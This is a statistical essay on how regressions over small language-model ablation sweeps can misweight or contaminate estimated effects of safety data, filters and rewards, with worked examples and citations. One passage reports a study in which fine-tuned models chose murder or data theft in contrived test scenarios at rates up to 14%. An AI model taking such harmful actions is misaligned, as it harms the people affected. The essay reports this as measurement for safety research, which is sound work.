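In the 14-run sweep, each model size had its own yes/no control, so the predicted treatment for a run was the share of runs of that size that were treated. That share can't exceed 1, so no treated run had a negative weight.

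Additive controls lack this protection. In the four-run sweep, the treated shares are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Going from small to large raises the share by 1 among the short runs and by 0 among the long ones. With additive controls, the fitted increase must be the same for both, so the least-squares estimate is 0.5. The estimated increase for length is also 0.5, so the fitted share rises from 0.25 for the small, short run to 1.25 for the large, long one. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille describe this as a classic case of linear regression extrapolating too far.

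If the team gave each of the four combinations its own control, every residual would be zero and the coefficient would be undefined. I think that is the correct answer to the question as posed, because no combination has both a treated and an untreated run. Any estimate has to rely on an assumption about how size and length combine.

The team can remove the negative weight by adding an untreated large, long run and keeping the additive controls. The effect weights then become 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, and the coefficient is −15. That run would take the most compute of any the team could add. An untreated large, short run would take less, but the treated large, long run would still have a weight of −1/4. The coefficient would be −5, which has the right sign but is much too small. The team could also train only four runs and leave the data out of the large, long one as well. The coefficient is then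 −10, the plain average of the effects in the two remaining treated runs, but the sweep has no evidence about the effect in the large, long run.

Dropping runs is less promising. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) plots the weights for a study of abolishing primary school fees and suggests dropping the last years of data until no treated observation has a negative weight. But in the four-run sweep, dropping the large, long run makes the coefficient undefined.

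### How uneven the effects have to be

The coefficient in the four-run sweep equals the effect in the large, short run plus the effect in the small, long run, minus the effect in the large, long run. If the data never does harm, the sign reverses only when the benefit in the large, long run is greater than the benefits in the other two combined.

de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille offer a general measure of this fragility. They scale the effect weights so that they average 1, and divide the size of the coefficient by the standard deviation of the scaled weights:

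$$\underline{\sigma} = \frac{|\beta|}{\sigma(w)}$$

The result is the smallest standard deviation of effects across the treated runs at which the true average effect could be zero. Here the scaled weights are 3, 3 and −3, with a standard deviation of 2.83, so the result is 10/2.83, or 3.5 points. Effects of +2.5, +2.5 and −5, for example, average zero but still give a coefficient of +10. A second version of the measure is the smallest standard deviation at which none of the effects has the same sign as the coefficient. Here it is 4.7 points, for example with effects of 0, 0 and −10. Differences of a few points between configurations are plausible, so a reader should put little trust in the +10 even without knowing the true effects.

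There is some evidence that the largest run can have the largest effect, as with Rathi and Radford's filter for medical text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning on viral proteins. The gain in accuracy on viral proteins grew with model size in all nine comparisons, although the paper's tests cover variation between proteins, not between independently trained models.

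Longer exposure may matter too. After Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on mathematics problems, ordinary sampling was safer if the safety data had entered at the start of pretraining or after 20% of it. Effects don't always grow with scale; the web-text filters stopped helping larger models. But a team that treats all its large and long runs risks the harmful pattern.

### A model of outcomes or a model of assignment

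Borusyak and Hull (2024), in *Negative Weights Are No Concern in Design-Based Specifications*, argue that negative weights are harmless if the regression rests on a correct account of how units came to be treated. They start from two different assumptions that could justify the same regression. One is a model of outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[y_i(0) \mid D_i, X_i] = \alpha + \gamma' X_i$$

For the sweep, this means that average outcomes without safety data would be additive in size and length, for treated and untreated runs alike. The other is a model of assignment:

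$$\mathbb{E}[D_i \mid y_i(0), \tau_i, X_i] = \lambda_0 + \lambda' X_i$$

This condition requires a run's expected treatment to be a linear function of the controls, and not to depend on how the run would turn out or how much it would benefit from treatment. Assigning treatment by a coin toss for each run satisfies it. The condition does not depend on any assumption about how training works.

In a large enough sweep, either assumption ensures that differences in the untreated outcomes don't bias the coefficient. What remains is a weighted average of the effects:

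$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\psi_i \tau_i]}{\mathbb{E}[\psi_i]}, \qquad \psi_i = d_i D_i$$

Borusyak and Hull call $\psi_i$ the *ex-post weight* because it depends on the assignment that occurred. Even when the model of untreated outcomes is correct, an ex-post weight can be negative and the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. Both happen in the four-run sweep, which satisfies the outcome model perfectly because every run would have ended at 40% without treatment.

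The assignment model also makes it possible to average each run's weight over all the assignments that could have occurred. Suppose a coin toss gives each run either 1,000 or 10,000 safety examples, and each additional thousand has the same effect within a run. In thousands, the mean dose is 5.5, so the residual is −4.5 or +4.5. A run's weight is its dose times its residual, which is 1 × (−4.5) = −4.5 at the low dose and 10 × 4.5 = 45 at the high dose. Low-dose runs have negative weights, even though they also received safety data, because they serve as the comparison group. Before the toss, however, every run has the same expected weight, (45 − 4.5)/2 = 20.25.

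This average is the *ex-ante weight*, and 20.25 is also the variance of the dose. The proof that the two always match, which Borusyak and Hull give in an online appendix, takes one line. The treatment is the prediction plus the residual, and under the assignment model the residual averages zero for every run:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i D_i \mid X_i, \tau_i] = \mathbb{E}[d_i^2 \mid X_i, \tau_i] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d_i \mid X_i, \tau_i]}_{0}\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda' X_i) = \text{Var}(D_i \mid X_i, \tau_i) \geq 0$$

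A variance can't be negative, so no run has a negative ex-ante weight. For a yes/no intervention with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, the same expression as in Angrist's formula.

Random assignment makes a treated run's negative weight harmless only if the controls also match the assignment probabilities. Suppose a team assigns safety data with a probability of 10% in small, short runs and 90% in all others. With additive controls, the predicted treatment for large, long runs is 1.1 however many runs the team trains. Those runs have an ex-ante weight of −17%, and with the effects used above (and −10 in small, short runs) the coefficient tends towards −6.5 instead of the true average of −15. Giving each combination of size and length its own control would remove the negative weight. In their slides, Borusyak and Hull require the expected treatment to be correctly specified for the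 result to hold.

### Coin flips on the same four runs

The theorem is about large samples, but with four runs we can check every case. Suppose that the team tosses a fair coin for each run, and that safety data would lower the rate by 10 points in the small, short run too. The true average effect over the four runs is then −15 points.

There are 16 possible assignments. In six of them the coefficient is undefined: all runs treated, none treated, or the treatment coinciding with one size or one length. The other ten are:

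| Runs with safety data | Estimate | Treated run with negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small, short only | −10 | none |
| Large, short only | −10 | none |
| Small, long only | −10 | none |
| Large, long only | −30 | none |
| Small, short and large, long | −20 | none |
| Large, short and small, long | −10 | none |
| All but small, short | +10 | large, long |
| All but large, short | −30 | small, long |
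| All but small, long | −30 | large, short |
| All but large, long | −10 | small, short |

The estimates average −15, exactly the true value. Nine are negative and one is +10. Each run has a weight of 1 when it is the only treated run and 1/2 when it is one of two. In the three assignments where it is one of three treated runs, its weights are 1, 1 and −1. Each run's weights therefore sum to 2.5 over the ten assignments, an average of 1/4.

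The average also stays correct when the outcome model fails. Suppose the large, long run would have ended at 60% without safety data and at 30% with it, so untreated outcomes are no longer additive. The ten estimates still average −15. One of them is still +10, but it now comes from the assignment that treats only the small, short run, which has no negative weight.

Arkhangelsky, Imbens and colleagues (2021), in *Double-Robust Two-Way-Fixed-Effects Regression For Panel Data*, did a similar check by simulation, with 100 units observed over four periods. In each of the three assignments they plot, a large fraction of the weights are negative, but when the weights are averaged over about a million assignments, none are negative. They assume that past treatment doesn't affect current outcomes, which is doubtful for successive checkpoints of one run.

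### One sweep in hand

A team with one small sweep gets the estimate in one row of the table, not the average. Even with no seed noise, the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 12 points around the true value. If the coin leaves the data out of only the small, short run, the team gets an estimate of +10, with the same outcomes and weights as a team that left the data out of that run to save money. But assigning by coin would usually have given a better estimate, while a team that always leaves the data out of the cheapest run would get +10 every time.

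Johansson and Nordin (2020), in *Inference in experiments conditional on observed imbalances in covariates*, discuss this problem for medical and social experiments. They point out that if a researcher's own experiment is visibly unbalanced, it doesn't much help that the estimator is right on average over all randomisations. In their example, a vaccine may work less well in older people, and the treated group turns out to be a year older on average. Knowing that it could equally have been a year younger doesn't much help. They recommend judging the estimate against assignments with the same imbalance. In the four-run sweep, that would mean assignments with the same weights, and the only such assignment is the one that gives +10.

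Johansson and Nordin attribute an opposing argument to Mutz and colleagues. If the assignment was random, no outcome of the draw is a failure, and researchers who adjust their analysis after seeing an imbalance may end up choosing the analysis they like. This is a serious concern in general, but here the team can easily address it by calculating the weights after the draw and settling on an analysis before training anything.

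Better still, the team can exclude bad assignments from the draw. Suppose it tosses a single coin to decide whether to treat the small, short run and the large, long run, or the other two. Each run still has an even chance of getting the safety data. The estimate is either −20 or −10, which again averages −15, and no weight is ever negative. The standard error from seed noise is also smaller, at $\sigma$ compared with $2\sigma$ when one or three runs are treated. If the team wants only one untreated run, it can at least pick that run at random. The estimate is then right on average, but has the wrong sign one time in four.

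When independent coin tosses assign a yes/no intervention, the problem also shrinks as the sweep grows. If there are many runs of each size and length, about half of each kind will be treated, so the predicted treatment will be close to 0.5 for all of them. Negative weights persist in the simulation by Arkhangelsky and colleagues because every unit has its own control variable, so adding units also adds control variables.

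### Four caveats

One of Borusyak and Hull's four caveats to their result is that, even without random assignment, negative ex-post weights need not reverse the sign of the estimate, because the effects may vary little, or in ways unrelated to the weights. *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects* (2025) also shows that, under some restrictions on the shape of the effects, an average with negative weights can be rewritten as one without them. In the four-run sweep, it would be enough to know that safety data never does harm and helps the large model no more after long training than after short training.

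Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 regressions from 116 papers and measure how often the problem matters in economics. Switching to a newer estimator that avoids negative weights changed the sign of about 15% of estimates with one method and 12% with another, though some of those changes were noise. Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 2.4% and 0.7%. Negative weights made up only 1.4% of the total absolute weight in the median regression.

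This is reassuring for economics, but I would not carry it over to small sweeps.

In the four-run sweep, negative weights make up a third of the total. Hull finds that sign changes are concentrated where that share is high and are more common when more units are treated throughout. The comparisons leave out regressions with fewer than ten effective clusters (roughly, independent units), a cutoff that would exclude many ablation sweeps.

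A coefficient can also have the right sign and still estimate the average effect poorly. If no weight is negative, a coefficient that shows a benefit guarantees only that at least one run benefited. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that avoiding sign reversals, unlike minimising the mean squared error, is not grounded in statistical decision theory.

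*Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (Halkiewicz, 2026) shows that positive weights alone don't make the usual confidence interval safe for the average effect. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time will do so 10% of the time if the coefficient's expected value is 0.65 standard errors away from the average effect. In a well-known minimum-wage dataset where every weight is positive, Halkiewicz estimates that the worst-case gap is at least 0.79 standard errors, though the actual gap may be smaller.

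Borusyak and Hull also warn that negative ex-ante weights do arise, even under random assignment, when one regression estimates the effects of several interventions, or of several doses entered as separate variables.

Their last caveat, about regressions with many controls, matters most for small sweeps. *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) shows that randomisation doesn't justify the regression model, and that adding controls creates a bias of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of units. Suppose a sweep has three small runs and one large run, and the team treats two of the four at random. Every run has an even chance of treatment, so by the variance formula they should all count equally. But with a control for size, the large run never counts, because there is no other large run to compare it with. If the effects are −10 in the small runs and −30 in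 the large one, the estimate is always −10, while the true average is −15.

Later work has answered much of this criticism for larger experiments. *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (Lin, 2012) shows that ordinary adjustment behaves well in large samples when the treated and untreated groups are the same size. *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2021) derives a formula that removes the small-sample bias. *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with many covariates* (2023) describes the original objections as fully resolved when the number of controls stays fixed as the experiment grows. A sweep with four runs and four coefficients is very far from that situation because it has only one run per coefficient.

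A team that assigns its runs by fair coin tosses doesn't need the controls to avoid bias. *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression* (2024) describes regression as a way to compare groups that recovers causal effects under the right design. When every run has equal odds of treatment, a simple difference in means is enough. Without controls, the predicted treatment is the same for every run and never exceeds 1, so no treated run can have a negative weight. Even if the tosses happen to treat every run except the small, short one, the difference in means is 23.3 − 40 = −16.7. But any real differences between sizes and lengths now add noise to the estimate, and in a sweep this small that noise could easily be larger than the effect.

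## What happens when one regression estimates several interventions?

When one regression estimates the effects of several interventions, the coefficient for one intervention can include the effects of another. Econometricians call this *contamination bias*. It can happen even if the team assigns the interventions at random and no run receives more than one.

Ablation tables make this kind of regression tempting because each row usually changes one thing. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tabulates 11 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model, with a column for what changed in each. It reports a separate score for every version, which avoids the problem. But someone combining such tables for several model families would probably fit one regression, with a yes/no variable (a *dummy*) for each intervention and each family.

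With a single family and no other controls, one regression can estimate several interventions without contamination, because each coefficient is the difference in means between the runs that got that intervention and the untreated runs. The effects of other interventions can contaminate a coefficient when the regression controls for family and the share of runs that get each intervention differs between families.

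### A false effect of −11 points

Suppose a team tests a data filter (A) and a new reward (B) on two model families, with ten runs in each. No run gets both. In family 1, the team randomly assigns four runs to A, five to B and one to neither. In family 2, it randomly assigns one to A, five to B and four to neither. Without any intervention, 40% of each run's answers would be harmful. The filter has no effect on this rate. The reward lowers it by 5 points in family 1 and by 35 points in family 2.

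The regression is

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_A A_i + \beta_B B_i + \gamma F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 for family 2. To find the weights behind $\beta_A$, we treat B as one more control and predict A from family and B together.

Among the runs without B, 80% of those in family 1 and 20% of those in family 2 got the filter, a gap of 60 points. No run with B got the filter, so the gap between families there is zero. The prediction is additive, so it must use the same gap for both kinds of run, and the least-squares fit gives 30 points.

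| Family | Intervention | Runs | Outcome | Predicted A | Residual | Weight per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.171 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 35% | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.073 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 40% | 0.65 | −0.65 | −0.317 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 40% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.317 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 5% | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.073 |
| 2 | none | 4 | 40% | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.171 |

The problem comes from the residuals of the B runs. A run with B can't also have A, so its predicted value for A should be zero, and so should its residual. But the prediction is above zero in family 1 and below zero in family 2.

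The squared residuals add up to 2.05. Adding the weights of the runs that share an intervention and a family gives

$$\beta_A = \underbrace{\tfrac{4(0.35)}{2.05}}_{0.683}\tau_{A1} + \underbrace{\tfrac{0.65}{2.05}}_{0.317}\tau_{A2} + \underbrace{\tfrac{5(0.15)}{2.05}}_{0.366}\left(\tau_{B2} - \tau_{B1}\right)$$

where $\tau_{A1}$ is the effect of A in family 1, and so on. Both effects of A are zero, so only the last term is left: 0.366 × (−35 + 5) ≈ −11. The regression credits a useless filter with removing 11 points of harmful answers.

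We can also see this from the fitted values. The regression estimates a single effect for B, −25.5 points. The B runs in family 1 ended at 35%, so an effect that large implies that untreated runs would end at about 60%. The family's only untreated run ended at 40%, but it has less influence on the fit than the five B runs. The fitted untreated rate for family 1 is therefore 54.6%, which makes the four filter runs, at 40%, look almost 15 points better than untreated ones.

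Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It determines which runs get the filter, but the weights depend only on how many runs of each kind there are in each family. Every possible assignment therefore gives the same weights and the same expected error, so neither averaging over assignments nor training more runs in the same proportions would reduce that expected error.

### Own weights and cross weights

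Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, prove the general result. For interventions that exclude one another, the coefficient on intervention $k$ is

$$\beta_k = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{kk}(W)\,\tau_k(W)] + \sum_{\ell \neq k} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k\ell}(W)\,\tau_\ell(W)]$$

Here $W$ stands for the controls, such as family, and $\tau_k(W)$ is the average effect of intervention $k$ in runs with those controls. The $\lambda_{kk}$ are the *own weights*, which average one. The $\lambda_{k\ell}$ are the *cross weights*, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call contamination weights. They average zero, so unless they are all zero, some are negative.

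The proof assumes that assignment is as good as random among runs with the same controls, and that the controls fit either the assignment or the untreated outcomes, as in Borusyak and Hull's two models. In the 20-run sweep, the family dummies fit the assignment, so the own weights can't be negative, but the cross weights remain.

The guarantee for a single randomly assigned intervention fails here because the other interventions act as control variables. For the guarantee to hold for A, the probability of getting A would have to be the sum of a term for family and a term for B. No such sum is possible, because a run with B has no chance of getting A in any family, while the chance for other runs depends on the family.

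Because the cross weights average zero, the contamination from each of the other interventions is a covariance, which we can split into three factors:

$$\text{corr}(\lambda_{k\ell}, \tau_\ell) \times \text{sd}(\lambda_{k\ell}) \times \text{sd}(\tau_\ell)$$

In the 20-run sweep, the cross weights are −0.73 in family 1 and +0.73 in family 2, so their standard deviation is 0.73. (The 0.366 above is half of this because each family has half of the runs.) The effects of B have a standard deviation of 15 points, and their correlation with the cross weights is −1. Multiplying these three numbers gives −11 again. If B had the same effect in both families, the contamination would be zero, no matter how uneven the assignment was.

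Before training, a team can calculate the cross weights and use them to work out how bad the contamination could be. If it is confident that B's effects differ by at most 10 points between the families, the filter's coefficient can be off by at most 3.7 points.

The leak from A into B's coefficient can be much smaller than the leak from B into A's. The coefficient for B includes only 0.059 times the difference between A's effects in the two families.

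### When the bias is small

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for contamination in Project STAR, a 1980s experiment that randomly assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to a small class, a regular class or a regular class with a teaching aide. The share of pupils in each group varied from school to school. The usual regression, with a dummy for each school, estimates that small classes raised kindergarten test scores by 5.31 percentile points and aides raised them by 0.21. Contamination accounts for 0.16 points of the small-class estimate and −0.18 points of the aide estimate, and neither amount is distinguishable from zero.

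The effects varied a lot between schools, with standard deviations of 10.9 points for small classes and 9.1 for aides. The contamination bias was small because the cross weights varied only moderately (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.11) and had little correlation with the effects. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rearranged the estimated effects among the schools to make this correlation as strong as possible, the bias rose to about 1.65 points for small classes and 1.52 for aides.

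They also re-analysed eight other studies. Across all nine, they found meaningful contamination in two of the three observational studies and in none of the six experiments. The two affected studies, both about racial disparities, had the greatest variation in the probability of belonging to each group.

A random draw is therefore somewhat reassuring, but a small sweep can be much worse than Project STAR. The cross weights in the 20-run example vary about five times as much, partly because family 1 has only one untreated run.

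A sweep also has fewer groups. Differences in effects that are unrelated to the weights mostly cancel across 79 schools, but two families give only two weights and two effects, so their correlation is exactly 1 or −1 unless the two weights or the two effects are equal. Any difference in B's effect between the families then enters A's coefficient without any cancellation.

### Three ways to remove the contamination

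The most direct remedy is to compare the runs with each intervention to the untreated runs of the same family, and then average over families. An *interacted regression* does this in one step by letting each intervention have a different effect in each family:

$$y_i = \alpha + \tau_A A_i + \tau_B B_i + \gamma F_i + \delta_A A_i (F_i - \bar F) + \delta_B B_i (F_i - \bar F) + \varepsilon_i$$

Subtracting the mean $\bar F$ makes $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ the average effects over the whole sweep. In the example, the filter runs end at the same rate as the untreated runs in both families, so the estimate for A is zero. The estimate for B is −20, the average of −5 and −35.

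Another option is to estimate one intervention at a time. For A, the team drops the ten B runs and fits the ordinary regression to the other ten. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues prove that this gives the easiest average effect to estimate, meaning the one with the smallest standard error when noise is equal everywhere. Its weight on each family is proportional to

$$\frac{p_0\, p_k}{p_0 + p_k}$$

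where $p_0$ is the untreated share and $p_k$ the share with intervention $k$. For A, this is 0.08 in both families. For B, it is 0.083 in family 1 and 0.222 in family 2, so the estimate is −26.8. Neither estimate is contaminated, but we can't compare them directly because they average over the families in different proportions.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore also offer a version with common weights, in which every intervention has the same weight on a given family. The weight is

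$$\lambda^{\text{CW}} = \left[\sum_k \frac{\pi_k(1 - \pi_k)}{p_k}\right]^{-1}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of intervention $k$ in the whole sweep and the sum includes the untreated runs. The sum is 2.84 for both families, so they count equally.

| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Family 1's share of the weight for A | Family 1's share of the weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regression, additive | −11.0 | −25.5 | 68% | 32% |
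| Interacted regression | 0 | −20.0 | 50% | 50% |
| One intervention at a time | 0 | −26.8 | 50% | 27% |
| Common weights | 0 | −20.0 | 50% | 50% |

For the additive regression, the table counts only the own weights.

In this sweep, all three remedies raise the standard error for A from $0.70\sigma$ to $0.79\sigma$. That small increase is worth accepting to remove an error of 11 points, though the additive regression would be the better choice if effects were the same in both families.

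The remedies can't replace missing runs. If family 1 had no untreated run, the interacted regression could not estimate the filter's effect there, because it would have nothing to compare the filter runs with. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had this problem with the Project STAR data and left out one school because it had no regular classes. Even with one untreated run in family 1, the estimates for both A and B depend heavily on that run's seed.

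### Balance and its cost in runs

A team that has not started training can prevent contamination by giving each intervention the same share of runs in every family. With three A runs, three B runs and four untreated runs in each family, the chance of getting the filter no longer depends on the family, and the cross weights are zero. The total is still 20 runs, and the standard error for A falls to $0.54\sigma$. This design suits interventions that can't be combined in one run, such as two versions of the same filter.

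If the interventions can be combined, a full factorial design is better still. Two families, each with the filter (A) on or off and B on or off, give eight configurations, or 16 runs with two seeds each. In each family, half of the runs with B and half of those without it now have the filter, so the predicted treatment is 0.5 for every run and the effects of B cancel out of the filter's coefficient. The standard error is $0.5\sigma$ with four fewer runs than before, because all 16 runs contribute to both estimates.

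Testing every combination of five on/off interventions takes 32 configurations. Two families double that to 64, and three seeds for each bring the total to 192 runs. Teams can reduce this by running a balanced subset of the configurations, known as a *fractional factorial*.

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five training settings, with five seeds each, at training budgets of 5 and 10 minutes. A single regression at each budget estimates all five effects. Doubling the batch size, for example, raised the prediction error by 0.082 bits per byte after 5 minutes of training and by 0.035 after 10. Because the design is balanced, each coefficient would be the same if the regression left out the other four settings.

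In a fraction, some effects can't be estimated separately, a problem called *aliasing*. In the design that Chavarro Polania used, the estimate for each setting also includes the interaction among the other four, which is probably small. Smaller fractions mix in effects that are harder to ignore. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, gives an example with seven factors in 16 runs, where the estimated effect of one factor also includes two interactions between pairs of other factors and five interactions among larger groups of factors.

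Contamination bias resembles partial aliasing. The change in B's effect from one family to the other is an interaction between B and family, and 0.366 of it ends up in the filter's coefficient. A standard fraction comes with a list of its aliases, but someone who fits one regression to an ablation table usually doesn't know that there are any.

A fraction can also omit the combination the team most wants to know about. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of an AI agent using 8 of the 16 combinations. The combination estimated to be best was not among the eight, so the researchers tested it separately.

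### Contamination or a real interaction?

Two interventions interact if the effect of one depends on whether the same run also has the other. Interaction is a property of training, so a better regression won't remove it. Contamination occurs when one intervention's effects change another's coefficient, and it results from the regression and the design of the sweep. In the 20-run sweep, no run has both A and B, so the data can't show whether they interact, but B's effects still change A's coefficient.

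A balanced factorial removes contamination but not interactions. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials, describes an experiment on feedback to clinicians that aimed to estimate each change's average effect over all settings of the others. Such an average may not describe any configuration that a team would use. Tice and colleagues tested a filter that lost almost all its effect when used alongside documents about well-behaved AI. A balanced regression would estimate the filter's effect as a drop of about 7 points, half the drop from the filter alone.

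*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tests five changes to a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each. One change adds a gate to the attention layers and narrows other layers to compensate. Adding only the gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction error). Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the margin of error.

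The other four changes can't have biased that average, because each of them is on equally often with and without the gate. The likely explanation is that some of them make the gate less useful. The most likely candidate is Muon, an alternative optimizer. The estimates imply that switching it on reduces the gate's benefit by about 0.023 nats, but the design can't separate this effect from a three-way interaction among the other three changes. Sengupta doesn't say which change is responsible. Running some of the 16 missing combinations could separate the two explanations, but repeating the same 16 with more seeds would not.

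The table by de la Fuente and Conmy contains a possible interaction that matters more for safety. They trained a model on answers written by Claude that express a particular philosophy, and measured how often it chose murder or data theft in contrived scenarios. The rate was about 2% after this training alone. It was 4.3% when they excluded the 5% of tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probability, and 4.0% when they mixed in answers written by the original model. With both changes, it was 14.0%. If the two effects were additive, the rate would have been about 6%.

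The extra 8 points come from comparing four rates directly, so they can't be contamination, but they could be a measurement problem. De la Fuente and Conmy did not evaluate all the versions together, and they report that an 8.3-point gap in another comparison shrank to 0.2 when they evaluated those versions together. The easiest check would be to re-evaluate all four versions in one session.

An analyst might try to correct for such drift by adding a dummy for each evaluation session, so that sessions play the same role as the families in the 20-run sweep. But if some sessions contained mostly one intervention and the effects differed between sessions, for example because the grader had become stricter, the dummies could themselves introduce contamination.

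## Which checkpoints identify an effect measured along training?

When a team evaluates several checkpoints of each run, each checkpoint has its own weight in the regression, and the weights can be very uneven. If an intervention starts partway through training, the checkpoints just after it starts can have large positive weights while the latest ones have negative weights. If the regression fits one slope across successive training stages, the estimate depends mostly on the first and last stages.

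### Two runs with different starting points

Suppose a team trains two runs and evaluates each at three checkpoints. It adds safety data to run A just after the first checkpoint and to run B just after the second. Without the data, 50% of answers would be harmful at every checkpoint. Adding the data lowers that rate by 10 percentage points at the next checkpoint and by 40 at the one after that, when the model has seen more of the data.

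The usual regression has one dummy per run and one per checkpoint:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Econometricians call this *two-way fixed effects*. The run dummies $\alpha_i$ absorb lasting differences between runs, and the checkpoint dummies $\lambda_t$ absorb changes during training that are common to all runs. As in the grid of sizes and lengths, the predicted treatment is the run's treated share plus the checkpoint's, minus the overall share.

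| Run | Checkpoint | Safety data | Outcome | Predicted treatment | Residual | Outcome weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no | 50% | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| A | 2 | yes | 40% | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1 |
| A | 3 | yes | 10% | 7/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| B | 1 | no | 50% | −1/6 | 1/6 | +1/2 |
| B | 2 | no | 50% | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| B | 3 | yes | 40% | 5/6 | 1/6 | +1/2 |

The effect weights are therefore +1 and −1/2 for run A and +1/2 for run B:

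$$\beta = 1(-10) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = +5$$

The data lowered the harmful-answer rate at all three treated checkpoints, by 20 points on average, but the coefficient is positive. The coefficient is also the average of two comparisons:

$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{A2} - y_{A1}) - (y_{B2} - y_{B1})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{B3} - y_{B2}) - (y_{A3} - y_{A2})\big]$$

The first bracket compares run A, as it starts on the safety data, with run B, which has not started. This comparison is sound and gives −10. The second bracket is a forbidden comparison because it uses run A, which is already treated, as the control. Run B improves by 10 points, but run A improves by another 30 over the same period because the effect is still growing. The regression treats those 30 points as a change that would have happened in any run, so the bracket comes to +20.

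If the effect fades instead, the coefficient overstates it. With effects of −40 at the start and −10 one checkpoint later, the coefficient would be −55, larger in magnitude than any of the actual effects. In *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess find this pattern in tax rebate data. Households spend more just after a rebate arrives, but the effect soon fades. A standard regression puts negative weights on some of the later effects, and the paper's own estimates of the spending are about half as large as the usual ones.

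Effects can also fade during training. In the Pythia language models that *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* examines, many passages show a memorisation effect right after the model trains on them but no detectable effect by the end of the first pass through the data. The paper estimates a separate effect for each pairing of a training step with a later checkpoint, rather than a single coefficient, using text the model never trained on as the comparison.

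### Adding a run that never gets the data

Now suppose the team adds a run C without safety data. The effect weights become 1/2 for run A's second checkpoint, 0 for its third and 1/2 for run B's third. The coefficient is −10, which has the right sign but is only the effect at the start. It would still be −10 if the later effect were 0 or −50.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* gives an exact condition for avoiding negative weights. It applies when every run has every checkpoint and no run is treated at the first one. Let $N_1$ be the number of checkpoints that never-treated runs have before the first start in any run. Let $N_0$ be the number of untreated checkpoints, from that start onwards, in runs that get the intervention later. No effect weight is negative if and only if

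$$N_1 \geq N_0$$

With runs A and B alone, $N_1$ is 0 and $N_0$ is 1 (run B's second checkpoint), so at least one weight must be negative. Adding run C raises $N_1$ to 1. The condition then holds with equality, and the smallest weight is zero.

Without a never-treated run, $N_1$ is always zero, so any difference in starting times produces a negative weight, however many checkpoints the team saves. With one never-treated run, saving more early checkpoints helps. One extra checkpoint before the first start would give the later effect a weight of 0.1 and change the coefficient to −13. A second never-treated run would do the same but take much more compute.

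The condition only rules out negative weights. Even with an unlimited number of never-treated runs, the effect weights in this example would approach 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the coefficient would approach −17.5, while the true average is −20.

A similar problem could arise with the models that Sam and colleagues started on safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and a fourth that they trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. They compared the finished models one by one, which avoids the problem. Suppose instead that someone evaluated all four models after 20%, 60% and 100% of pretraining, just before any change in the data, and fitted a two-way regression. The effects at these three checkpoints for the model given safety data from the start would have weights of +0.3, 0 and −0.3, so a better result from the finished version of that model would lower the estimated benefit.

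### Random starting times

Randomizing the starting times doesn't solve the problem. If we flip a coin to choose whether A or B starts first, the coefficient is +5 either way.

This is consistent with Borusyak and Hull's result that random assignment rules out negative ex-ante weights. At the third checkpoint, each run has a weight of −1/2 if it started first and +1/2 if it started second, so its ex-ante weight is zero. But the contributions from the two cases cancel only if the effect at that checkpoint is the same in both, and here it is −40 for an early start and −10 for a late one.

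*Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) proves that when starting dates are random, the standard estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of effects. In this panel that average is +5, so an unbiased estimate of it is not very useful.

### Estimating each effect separately

Replacing the single treatment variable with two, one for the first checkpoint after the start and one for the next, gives the correct estimates of −10 and −40 in the two-run panel. But no untreated run is left at the third checkpoint, so the −40 estimate depends on assuming that the effect at the start is the same in both runs. If starting later worked better and the data lowered run B's rate by 30 points at once, the estimate for the later effect would be −20, although the true effect would still be −40. *Revisiting Event Study Designs*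 calls this *spurious identification*.

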